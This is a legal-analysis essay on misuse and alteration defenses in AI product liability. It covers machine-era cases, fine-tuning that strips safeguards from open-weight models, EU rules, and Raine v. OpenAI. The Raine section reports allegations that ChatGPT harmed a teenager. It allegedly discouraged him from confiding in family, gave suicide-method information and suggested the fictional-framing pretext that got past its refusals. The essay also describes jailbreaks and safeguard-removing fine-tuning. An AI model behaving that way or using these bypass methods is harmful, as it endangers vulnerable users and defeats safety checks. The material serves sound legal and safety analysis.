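# Product misuse and substantial-alteration defenses in AI liability

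## How the two defenses worked before AI

Product misuse and substantial alteration are defenses in product liability, the law that decides when a product's maker or seller must pay for harm the product causes. In the misuse defense, the maker argues that the harm came from a use it could not reasonably have foreseen. In the substantial-alteration defense, it argues that the harm came from a significant change someone made after the product left its control. Most of the leading cases concern machinery. The defenses matter for AI because people use models in ways that developers forbid, and because some models can be changed by anyone who downloads them. OpenAI pleaded misuse in November 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over a teenager's suicide. The European Union has a single directive on product liability, but in the United States it is mostly state law, and the states disagree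 about both defenses.

### Negligence, strict liability and defect

A person hurt by a product can sue in negligence, strict liability, or both. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In the nineteenth century, a maker generally owed that care only to whoever had bought the product from it. New York's highest court dropped that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and a wheel made of bad wood crumbled while he was in the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a maker owes care to later users, whatever the contracts say, if it knows that careless work would probably endanger them. A bare possibility of danger was not enough, because almost any product, if defective, can be dangerous in some use.

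Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if the maker was careful. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). According to that ruling, as quoted in a later opinion on Justia, a maker is liable when it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone.

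The two claims that matter most here are design defect and failure to warn. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product more dangerous than the law allows. New York juries weigh the design's usefulness against its danger. California juries may do something similar, or may ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about.

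Both claims cover reasonably foreseeable uses as well as the use the maker intended. A use is reasonably foreseeable if a sensible maker who knows its trade would have expected that kind of use, even if not the particular case. A chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs, though it cannot know who will do so or when.

A maker can answer a claim by denying that the product had a defect or that the defect caused the injury. The plaintiff then has to prove whichever part is disputed. In an affirmative defense, the defendant instead asserts a further fact that defeats or reduces the claim even if the plaintiff proves their case, and the defendant usually has to prove that fact. This difference matters most when there is little evidence, because the side with the burden of proof then loses.

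### The two Restatements

Much of the common vocabulary comes from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. They are not binding until a court adopts them, and many courts have. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects if the product was expected to reach the user without substantial change and did so. Substantial alteration therefore began as a limit within the rule itself. The comments to the section cover misuse. For example, a seller is not liable when a bottle breaks because someone knocked it against a radiator to remove the cap.

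The drafters thought a seller could remain liable after a later change to the product, depending on whether responsibility for finding and preventing the danger had passed to the person who made the change. Someone who sells coffee beans contaminated with arsenic stays liable even though the buyer roasts them. The maker of pig iron is less likely to be liable for a child's tricycle that a distant buyer makes from it.

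The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) made foreseeability central. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, a maker can also be liable for foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification under the comments to that section. Comment p, which covers all three, does not automatically release the maker from liability. What people do to a product after sale may be relevant to whether it was defective, what caused the harm, or how to divide the blame, and the comment lets each state decide who bears the burden of proof.

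Practitioners still describe the defenses more simply. Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety* that a plaintiff cannot recover if the product had been materially altered and the alteration caused the injury. They limit the misuse defense to "unforeseeable" misuse but put no such limit on alteration, a distinction that matters in New York law.

### New York: the gate and the grinder

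Gerald Robinson, seventeen, was badly hurt when his hand went into the plastic-molding machine he operated. His employer had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the machine's safety gate, according to Lewis's short case brief, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*. Robinson won at trial against the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, but in 1980 New York's highest court overturned the verdict on both negligence and strict liability.

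Reed-Prentice had known what its customer was doing to the gate, so the accident was foreseeable. The court held that foreseeability made no difference. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc.*, a later ruling of the same court, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) quotes the central passage: a manufacturer is not responsible for changes that destroy a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been." Its duty is to sell a machine that is safe when sold. Robinson's accident could not have happened with the gate intact. The court thought a wider duty would make manufacturers pay for every injury that involved a product.

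In the second case, Hobart Corporation had sold a meat grinder in 1961 with a guard but no warning. Hobart then learned that many buyers were removing the guards, and from 1962 it put warnings on its grinders. The 1961 grinder still had its guard when it reached a grocery store, where someone removed the guard. In 1993 Luis Liriano, also seventeen, lost his right hand and lower forearm while feeding meat into the grinder. He had recently come to the United States, had worked at the store for a week, and had used the grinder two or three times without any instruction.

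The trial judge dismissed the plaintiff's design claim and let the warning claim go to the jury. A federal appeals court then asked New York's high court whether a warning claim can survive when *Robinson* would defeat a design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the high court held that it can. The judges reasoned, in the text that Open Casebook reproduces, that nobody can sensibly weigh a design against every change owners might later make, whereas a label costs little. They also thought the manufacturer was best placed to learn what owners do to its machines, and noted that its duty to warn can continue after the sale. For warnings, they saw no material difference between foreseeable misuse and foreseeable alteration.

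The ruling does not require a maker to warn of an obvious danger, and the maker may escape liability for failing to warn if the injured person already knew of the hazard or helped remove the guard. The court also worried that warning against a long list of foolish practices would distract people from the warnings they need.

When the case went back to the federal court in 1999, Hobart could still argue that it had no duty to warn because most people know a meat grinder is dangerous. Judge Guido Calabresi answered that a warning can tell people not only that a thing is dangerous but also that there is a safer way to do the job. Even a worker who understood the danger might not know that guards came with the grinder and that he could ask for one. Liriano also did not have to prove that a label would have prevented his injury. Because a missing warning tends to cause this kind of injury, Hobart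 had to show that it had not done so here. Hobart lost, but the jury had assigned it only 5% of the liability and the store 95%, and after a partial retrial Liriano himself bore a third of the fault.

*Hoover* shows the limits of the *Robinson* defense. A farmer used a post-hole digger in a way that made its plastic safety shield keep hitting the ground. After some years the shield would no longer stay on, and he threw it away without buying a $40 replacement. He lent the digger to a friend, whose sixteen-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, caught her jacket in the unshielded driveline and lost an arm. A jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 30% of the blame on the farmer and most of the rest on the companies behind the machine. The high court upheld the verdict. As Abdus-Salaam explains, *Robinson* protects a maker whose product was safe when sold, and a company that wants the case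 dismissed before trial must first show that the product met that condition. Bowers had evidence that the shield was too weak for ordinary farm work. A plaintiff can also win by showing that the maker deliberately built the machine to run without its safety feature.

The *Hoover* companies also argued that driving the shield into the ground was misuse, and the court applied a different test to that argument. Foreseeability is relevant to misuse, though not to substantial modification of a safety device, and the companies had not shown that this misuse was unforeseeable. The dissenting judge, Robert Smith, objected that a rule that protects only careful designers protects nobody, since careful designers don't need it. The objection has some force, because *Hoover* brings the quality of the design back into a defense that was supposed to settle cases without it. But a shield that routine work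 destroys is a poor example of the "safe product" the *Robinson* court had in mind.

### California: one test for both

California covers misuse and modification in a single jury instruction, Civil Jury Instructions (CACI) No. 1245. The defendant must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the defendant's possession, and that the misuse or modification was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions (CACI) Revisions* (2013), a draft for comment, contains the instruction, and CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a guide for the insurance-claims trade, quotes the same wording.

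The plaintiff has a light opening burden. Under the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the plaintiff must offer evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The burden then shifts to the maker, who can still win. In *Perez v. VAS S.p.A.* (2010, on Justia), which involved an industrial rewinding machine, the trial judge put the burden on the wrong side. The maker won anyway because the evidence supported a finding that the worker's use was unforeseeable and was the only cause of his injury.

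The phrase "highly extraordinary" comes from the law of superseding cause, under which a later act can be so extraordinary that the law treats it as the cause of the harm and releases the earlier actor. Someone else's ordinary carelessness does not qualify if it was foreseeable, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*. The maker has to foresee only the risk of harm, not the particular act. Judges usually leave the matter to the jury. In *Chavez v. Glock, Inc.* (2012), which the notes cite, a pistol maker blamed the injured man for failing to store his gun safely, and the appeals court refused to end the case on that ground before trial.

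The sole-cause requirement follows from the way California divides blame. If a defect and a misuse both contributed to an injury, a jury can assign a share of the blame to each, so there is no reason to clear the maker of all liability. There is nothing to divide only when the misuse caused the whole injury. The drafting committee remarked that if misuse truly were the sole cause, the product would not be defective at all. The complete defense is therefore close to a denial of the plaintiff's case, except that the maker has to prove it.

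### The same accident in both states

Suppose a bakery buys a dough roller with a well-made guard. The owner unscrews the guard to make cleaning faster, as bakery owners often do, and a new worker loses a hand.

In New York the design claim probably fails because the guard was sound at the time of sale and the owner disabled it. Under *Robinson*, it does not matter that this is common in the trade. The worker's better claim is that the roller carried no warning against running it without the guard. Trade practice supports this claim because it shows that the maker should have known owners would run the roller that way.

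In California those habits defeat the maker's complete defense to either claim. The maker would struggle to show that an event is highly extraordinary if it happens in bakeries every week. The worker could still lose if a jury finds that the roller was well designed and carried an adequate warning. The missing guard alone does not defeat the design claim, but the maker can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the bakery. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* allow this when the modification was a substantial factor in the injury.

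Even when a plaintiff's misuse was foreseeable, comparative fault can reduce the damages by the plaintiff's share of the blame. The Supreme Court of California applied this principle to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). If the bakery worker knew about the guard and reached in anyway, a jury might set the damages at $10 million and the worker's share of the blame at 30%, leaving the owner aside. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, the jury reports the percentage and the judge reduces the damages, so the maker would owe $7 million. The maker would owe nothing if it had proved the complete defense.

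### The AI terms

An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights and therefore its behavior. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor and update it, and people use it over the internet. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards were meant to block.

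Fine-tuning changes the product, while a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and is therefore a way of using it. If courts apply the machine cases to models, fine-tuning that removes a safeguard resembles the hole in the gate in *Robinson*, and a jailbreak falls under misuse. California would apply the same test to both. In New York, a developer that foresaw both could still invoke *Robinson* against a design claim over the fine-tuned model, but its foresight would count against it in a case about the jailbreak.

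## From 2023: who answers for a fine-tuned or open-weight model

In the machine cases, a court could usually identify the business that had altered the machine. The person who alters a published AI model may be anonymous and may have passed the altered version on to thousands of strangers. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. By 2023, researchers were asking who would be liable for the resulting harm.

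Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, considered the extreme case of a terrorist who starts a pandemic with help from a model whose safeguards someone has removed. They read the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, as making whoever releases a model liable for foreseeable harms. But they expected liability to fall on the unknown person who had tuned and released the dangerous version, not on the original developer.

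They thought this result unreasonable and proposed a different rule, modeled on nuclear power, where a plant's owner pays for damage regardless of fault. A developer that published a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would pay for any catastrophe above a set threshold of deaths or economic damage, no matter who caused it. The developer would also have to carry insurance. As in ordinary tort law, the catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, with evidence that the risk was known.

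Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were also concerned with fine-tuners who mean no harm. They found that training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, though less than a deliberate attack does. In their example, a customer adapts a model into an educational chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safeguards and takes no precautions of its own. If fine-tuning has weakened those safeguards without the customer noticing, the chatbot may give students harmful material. Qi and colleagues warn that this could lead to legal liability as well as injury.

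The alteration defense fits the terrorist's model better than the school's. The school chatbot resembles the post-hole digger in *Hoover*, whose shield broke down under routine farm work. Qi and colleagues point out that Meta's guide to its open-weight Llama 2 models suggested fine-tuning them for particular products. OpenAI offered fine-tuning as a service. A developer that recommends a change can hardly call it a third party's interference. A plaintiff could also argue that safeguards were never adequate if they fail under recommended use.

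### What developers now expect

By late 2026, an open-weight developer could not easily claim that it had not foreseen tampering. In November, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and the model developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The framework tells developers to judge a release by the most that a well-resourced fine-tuner could get out of the model, and to attack the model themselves before publishing it. It recommends full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as the original. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also expect a skilled team to remove the safeguards and republish the model, which people with no skill can then download.

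Z.AI followed a similar plan when it released GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of harmful use, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Some developers' legal terms also suggest that they worry about later modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that these terms disclaim liability for such changes.

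Courts judge foreseeability by what the industry knows, so a plaintiff could use one developer's framework as evidence against another, even though the framework binds nobody and the other company can say it never agreed to it. A developer that tests for tampering creates a record that it foresaw the risk, but skipping the tests would not help much now that the risk is common knowledge in the industry.

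In California, this evidence probably defeats the complete defense, because a change that developers plan for is not "highly extraordinary." The developer could still ask the jury to put most of the blame on the fine-tuner. In New York, *Robinson* may make the same evidence irrelevant to a design claim.

To use *Robinson*, the developer would have to show that the model was safe when released, and it is not obvious how a court should judge that. The model may have refused every harmful request in the developer's tests, but the file people downloaded already contained the ability to answer them, behind safeguards the developer knew users could remove. If the court looks only at how the unmodified model behaves, the developer has a good case. If it treats the ease of removing the safeguards as part of the design, *Robinson* may not protect the developer.

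A failure-to-warn claim avoids this difficulty, as it did in *Liriano*, but only some plaintiffs could use it. If the developer had told the company behind the school chatbot that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, the company might have tested its product. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose already knows that fine-tuning can weaken them, so a warning would give that person no new information.

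### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument against holding the original developer liable is that it no longer controls the model. Tse and colleagues explain that once the weights are public, the developer cannot see who uses them, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model. A corrected version helps only if people choose to install it. Gopal and colleagues cite policy analysts who opposed developer liability for this reason. Williams and colleagues add that an original developer is unlikely to predict or deal with the risks of every possible modification.

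Losing control of a model after release is a good reason not to blame its developer for failing to monitor or repair it, but a weaker reason to excuse the release itself. A meat grinder's manufacturer also loses control of the product when it is sold, and its liability for the design depends on what it did before the sale. An AI developer has full control of a model until it chooses to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that the loss of control calls for more caution before release. They think a capability that would be acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish.

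A plaintiff with a design claim would usually need to point to a safer alternative. One candidate is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, since a fine-tuner cannot reactivate an ability the model never had. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers patch afterwards, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies later.

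The plaintiff might also argue that the developer should have kept the model hosted. The developer would answer that a hosted model is a different product, because researchers could not study its weights and organizations with sensitive data could not run it on their own machines. A jury weighing the design's usefulness against its danger would have to take those benefits seriously. The developer could add that other models already offered the same help, in which case its release may have made little difference.

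Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that developers who give software to the public must still take due care, however generous or useful the gift. He compares the idea that free release should itself protect a developer to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. This is a convincing answer to a claim of blanket immunity, but not to the alteration defense, which a company that sold its weights could plead just as easily. Developers can also meet the standard of due care, and a developer that filtered its data, tested for tampering and released the model in stages would have a reasonable case that it did so.

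### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses modification directly. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and cover death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data.

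Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. A business that sells a fine-tuned model could therefore be liable as if it had built the model, unless it proves that its changes did not affect the defective part. The rule covers only commercial supply, so it may not apply to a hobbyist who posts a modified version for free.

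The original developer does not automatically escape liability. Its closest equivalent to the alteration defense is to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it put the model on the market. It loses that defense if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes any it authorized or consented to. A provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for a customer would find it hard to deny control.

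It is less clear whether releasing a model's weights openly counts as consent to later modifications. A license that lets anyone modify the model looks like consent. But according to the European Union's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or by failing to forbid it. An express license goes further than that, so a court could decide either way.

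The Directive relies on product safety law to define a substantial modification. Where safety law sets no threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the danger and the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. Under this fallback definition, if a developer follows the advice of Tse and colleagues and lists the removal of safeguards in its risk assessment, a business that later removes them may not count as a manufacturer. The original developer may then be the only manufacturer left to sue.

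In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the recitals, includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances." The examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behavior of children. This easily covers a teenager who asks a study chatbot about something other than homework, but not someone who strips out safeguards to commit a crime.

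If the original model was defective, the developer owes the victim full compensation even when someone else's act contributed to the harm. It can then try to recover money from any other liable business. A contract cannot limit what the developer owes an injured person, so the disclaimers that Williams and colleagues mention would not protect it against a victim's claim under the Directive.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. It would then get something close to the immunity that Choi rejects, although it could still face claims under national negligence law. A company that gives away weights to attract customers probably would not qualify, because free supply can still be commercial.

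### The one-third-of-compute test

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates safety and leaves liability to other laws. It places duties such as documentation on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

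Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, takes around 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is 1/500,000 of the threshold, but it can be enough to change the model's risk greatly. To reach the threshold, the fine-tuner would have to train on 5 trillion tokens.

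A fine-tuner that cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the example would still be below this threshold by a factor of about 8,000.

The high threshold is deliberate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fine-tuners should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most can build on existing models without heavy regulation. This sensibly spares small companies paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger because a short training run can remove a model's safeguards. The guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act.

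A developer could still cite in its defense the Commission's view that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk. This would help if another company had retrained the model on an enormous scale, but not much if someone had cheaply removed its safeguards, which is the kind of change that Tse and colleagues tell developers to test for.

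Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid test. They would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning," a structured check for major risks from the modification. A fine-tuner could become a provider by exceeding the threshold or failing the check. Training on hate speech would fail the check however little computation it took, but training on well-curated industrial data would usually pass. They also argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should count as a new manufacturer under the Directive if the Directive's other conditions are met.

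The combination is better than computing power alone, particularly if it also decides who is liable, because almost no fine-tuner would count as a manufacturer if courts used only the one-third threshold. But many of Hacker and Holweg's examples depend on what the training data contain, and Qi and colleagues found that harmless data can weaken safeguards too. A quick look at the lessons used to train the school chatbot might reveal nothing wrong, so the fine-tuner would have to test the finished model.

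### Dividing the liability

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by testing whether the unmodified model produces the same harmful output. If it does in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer would be liable. If it does not, the modification must have caused the harm, and the fine-tuner alone would be liable. If both contributed, the victim could recover from either. The test is practical for open-weight models because anyone can keep a copy of the original.

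The comparison works well when fine-tuning has added something, such as false accusations learned from new training data, but less well when it has only removed a safeguard. In that case the original model refuses the request and the modified version answers it, so all the liability moves to the fine-tuner, even if the dangerous knowledge came from the original training. This is in effect the same result as in *Robinson*. Hacker and Holweg allow for a different result, since they accept that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse. They cite *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan* (1995), an Ohio case in which the court recognized that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect.

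Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would also put more responsibility on the fine-tuner. Zhang argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, when it changes what the model can do and how risky it is. Under Zhang's "capability reconfiguration liability," responsibility would depend on who controls the model's capabilities. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the process and be separately liable for their data. An objective test would determine whether they should have foreseen new capabilities. They would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

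This proposal suits a company that adapts a model for sale, because the company knows its data and can test the result. The records would also help a court work out what had changed. The proposal is less useful against the anonymous fine-tuner whom Gopal and colleagues had in mind, who will keep no records and probably could not pay for a catastrophe. If fine-tuners alone were liable, victims would then get nothing. The Directive addresses this only by letting countries use public or private compensation schemes when nobody liable can pay.

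There is little evidence so far of how often such cases arise. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce." They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm, and that journalists tend to report AI misuse without establishing which model was used or whether anyone had altered it. For example, modified image generators can make more realistic deepfakes, but Williams and colleagues did not know whether those in news reports came from modified models.

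The scarcity may therefore reflect poor tracing as much as a low rate of harm, and poor tracing would affect the lawsuits too. A California developer, which bears the burden of proving alteration, could find it hard to do so. A victim must first connect the harmful output to the developer's model, which may be difficult if the version that produced it came from an anonymous account. The Directive eases part of the victim's burden when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the victim shows that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, the court must presume that it was or did. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

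## November 2025: OpenAI's answer in Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* does not have this tracing problem, because OpenAI hosted ChatGPT itself and the user's parents found the conversations on his devices after his death. The case concerns how he used the model, not any change to it.

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) pleads strict liability and negligence, each for both design and failure to warn. It also pleads wrongful death, a breach of California's unfair competition law, and a survival action, a claim Adam could have brought himself. The Raines seek damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and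 other vulnerable users.

The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to keep people talking. They say it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from opening up to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation. No court has yet tested these allegations.

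### What OpenAI pleaded

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company pointed to the full chat history, in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

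OpenAI argued as a fallback that, if the harm could be attributed to any cause, it resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT or his unauthorized, unintended, unforeseeable or improper use of it. A press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the passage.

OpenAI based this argument on its terms of use, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. Users under 18 need a parent's consent. All users must follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to a sentence PC Gamer quotes from the filing. They also may not bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations," according to the TechCrunch report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. OpenAI says Adam broke this rule by presenting his requests as fiction or academic work. Under the terms, people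 use ChatGPT at their sole risk and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

According to Particle.news' digest *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, the answer also raised comparative fault and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. The law fits this case awkwardly because OpenAI's own model generated the replies the Raines are suing over.

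The public cannot yet check either side's account against the full chats. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal, and that the original complaint had quoted selected portions that needed more context. In a December update, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the material sealed, and that the court would decide what to make public.

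The Raines say that ChatGPT offered crisis resources and then carried on with the conversation. If that is right, 100 referrals are compatible with their case, and the number of referrals may not be the real dispute.

### A use that OpenAI had banned

Under CACI 1245, California's jury instruction on misuse, OpenAI would have to prove that Adam's use was too extraordinary to foresee. OpenAI's terms of use make that harder to prove, since a company that prohibits a use has evidently thought of it. But a prohibition alone is only modest evidence of foreseeability, because lawyers fill terms of use with remote possibilities. And if courts treated every prohibition as an admission, companies would have a reason to prohibit less.

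Besides prohibiting the use of ChatGPT for self-harm, OpenAI ran software that scored messages for signs of it. According to the Raines, OpenAI's behavior guidelines had covered the subject since 2022. ChatGPT's referrals help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not cause the death, but they are also evidence of foresight, because ChatGPT could hardly have made them so consistently if OpenAI had not prepared it for suicidal users.

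In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, so it is difficult to call these signs highly extraordinary.

OpenAI has two answers to this. It published the estimate six months after Adam died, so the figure does not prove what the company knew in April. The estimate also counts everyone who showed such signs, while OpenAI complains of a narrower misuse, getting around safeguards with a false pretext. A court that defined the use that narrowly might find it less foreseeable. However, OpenAI only had to foresee the risk of harm, and there is an obvious risk that a person in crisis will keep pressing a general-purpose chatbot for dangerous information. OpenAI's foreseeability argument therefore probably fails even without the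 estimate.

The Raines' figures on flagged messages concern what OpenAI knew about Adam in particular. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user for later conversations, had allegedly recorded that he was sixteen.

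A manufacturer does not need this much notice for a use to be foreseeable. Hobart, which made the meat grinder in *Liriano*, knew that shops removed the guards but could not watch individual workers use the machine. The figures matter more to the negligence claims, where the Raines can argue that OpenAI had repeated warnings and did nothing. OpenAI could reply that 196 of the 377 messages scored 50% or less, that an automated score is not the same as an employee reading the message, and that a flag does not show whether someone is seeking comfort or making a plan. These replies are reasonable for a single message but much weaker for a pattern that grew over four months.

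The software was also inconsistent. The Raines allege that the last image Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could cite that score to show it had no notice of the immediate danger, but the Raines can cite it as evidence that the safeguard was defective.

### Possession and sole cause

CACI 1245 applies to misuse after the product "left" the defendant's possession. A literal reading rules out the defense because ChatGPT never left OpenAI's possession. OpenAI's computers generated every reply, and OpenAI could change the model or close the account at any time.

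OpenAI could argue that the phrase was written for physical goods and that a judge should adapt it. On this view, the requirement is meant to separate what the maker did from what the user did later, and the moment a person starts typing is a sensible equivalent of the moment a machine leaves the factory. That is plausible, but a factory's part in an accident is over when the machine is shipped, whereas OpenAI's system generated a reply in every exchange. Even if each reply "left" OpenAI when it reached Adam's screen, the prompt alleged to be misuse came before that reply.

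The literal reading may be too strict, since it would deny the defense to every hosted service, however bizarre the user's conduct. OpenAI's continuing control is better used as evidence. The Raines allege that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, such as a whole book, and that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about self-harm too. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, OpenAI cannot say it had no way to intervene after release.

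The misuse must also be the sole cause of the harm, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pleading. OpenAI attributes the death "in whole or in part" to misuse, but only "in whole" would support the complete defense. In its main argument on causation, OpenAI also cites other causes, such as Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the people who ignored him. Defendants may plead inconsistent alternatives, but a jury that accepted that argument would have trouble finding that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT was the only cause.

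### Jailbreak or design failure

OpenAI's strongest argument is that Adam allegedly lied to ChatGPT about his purpose. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide could not help novelists, nurses and students who have legitimate reasons to ask. ChatGPT therefore has to rely to some extent on what users tell it, and someone who lies takes advantage of that. OpenAI's terms also forbid such deception.

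The Raines reply that ChatGPT taught Adam the pretext. They allege that when he asked about methods, it offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle." Later, they say, when it resisted a question and gave crisis resources, he said he was building a character, and it answered. If the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI will struggle to describe the pretext as an ingenious attack, because it took one short sentence and fictional framing was already among the best-known jailbreaks.

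They also say the pretext worked because of OpenAI's own rules. According to their complaint, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions." In May 2024, they allege, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse outright with one to give users space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead.

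OpenAI has a serious argument for the gentler approach, because a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected and with nobody to talk to. A jury weighing the design's benefits against its dangers should count that. But the safer design the Raines need would also continue the conversation, while withholding information about suicide methods whatever reason the user gives.

Other evidence suggests that the safeguards could fail without any trick. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." The Raines also cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, a later model, which reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers used single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before releasing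 it. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so the difference in scores may not be due to length alone. Long conversations are an ordinary way to use a chatbot, so OpenAI cannot blame a user for having one.

Whether a jailbreak counts as misuse should therefore depend on how much effort it took. Developers build safeguards to stop people who try to get past them, so such an attempt cannot fully excuse the developer when a safeguard fails. An expert who spends weeks on an attack has a much weaker claim that the design was defective than a teenager who says he is writing a story. If a defective design and misuse both contributed to the harm, California juries divide the blame.

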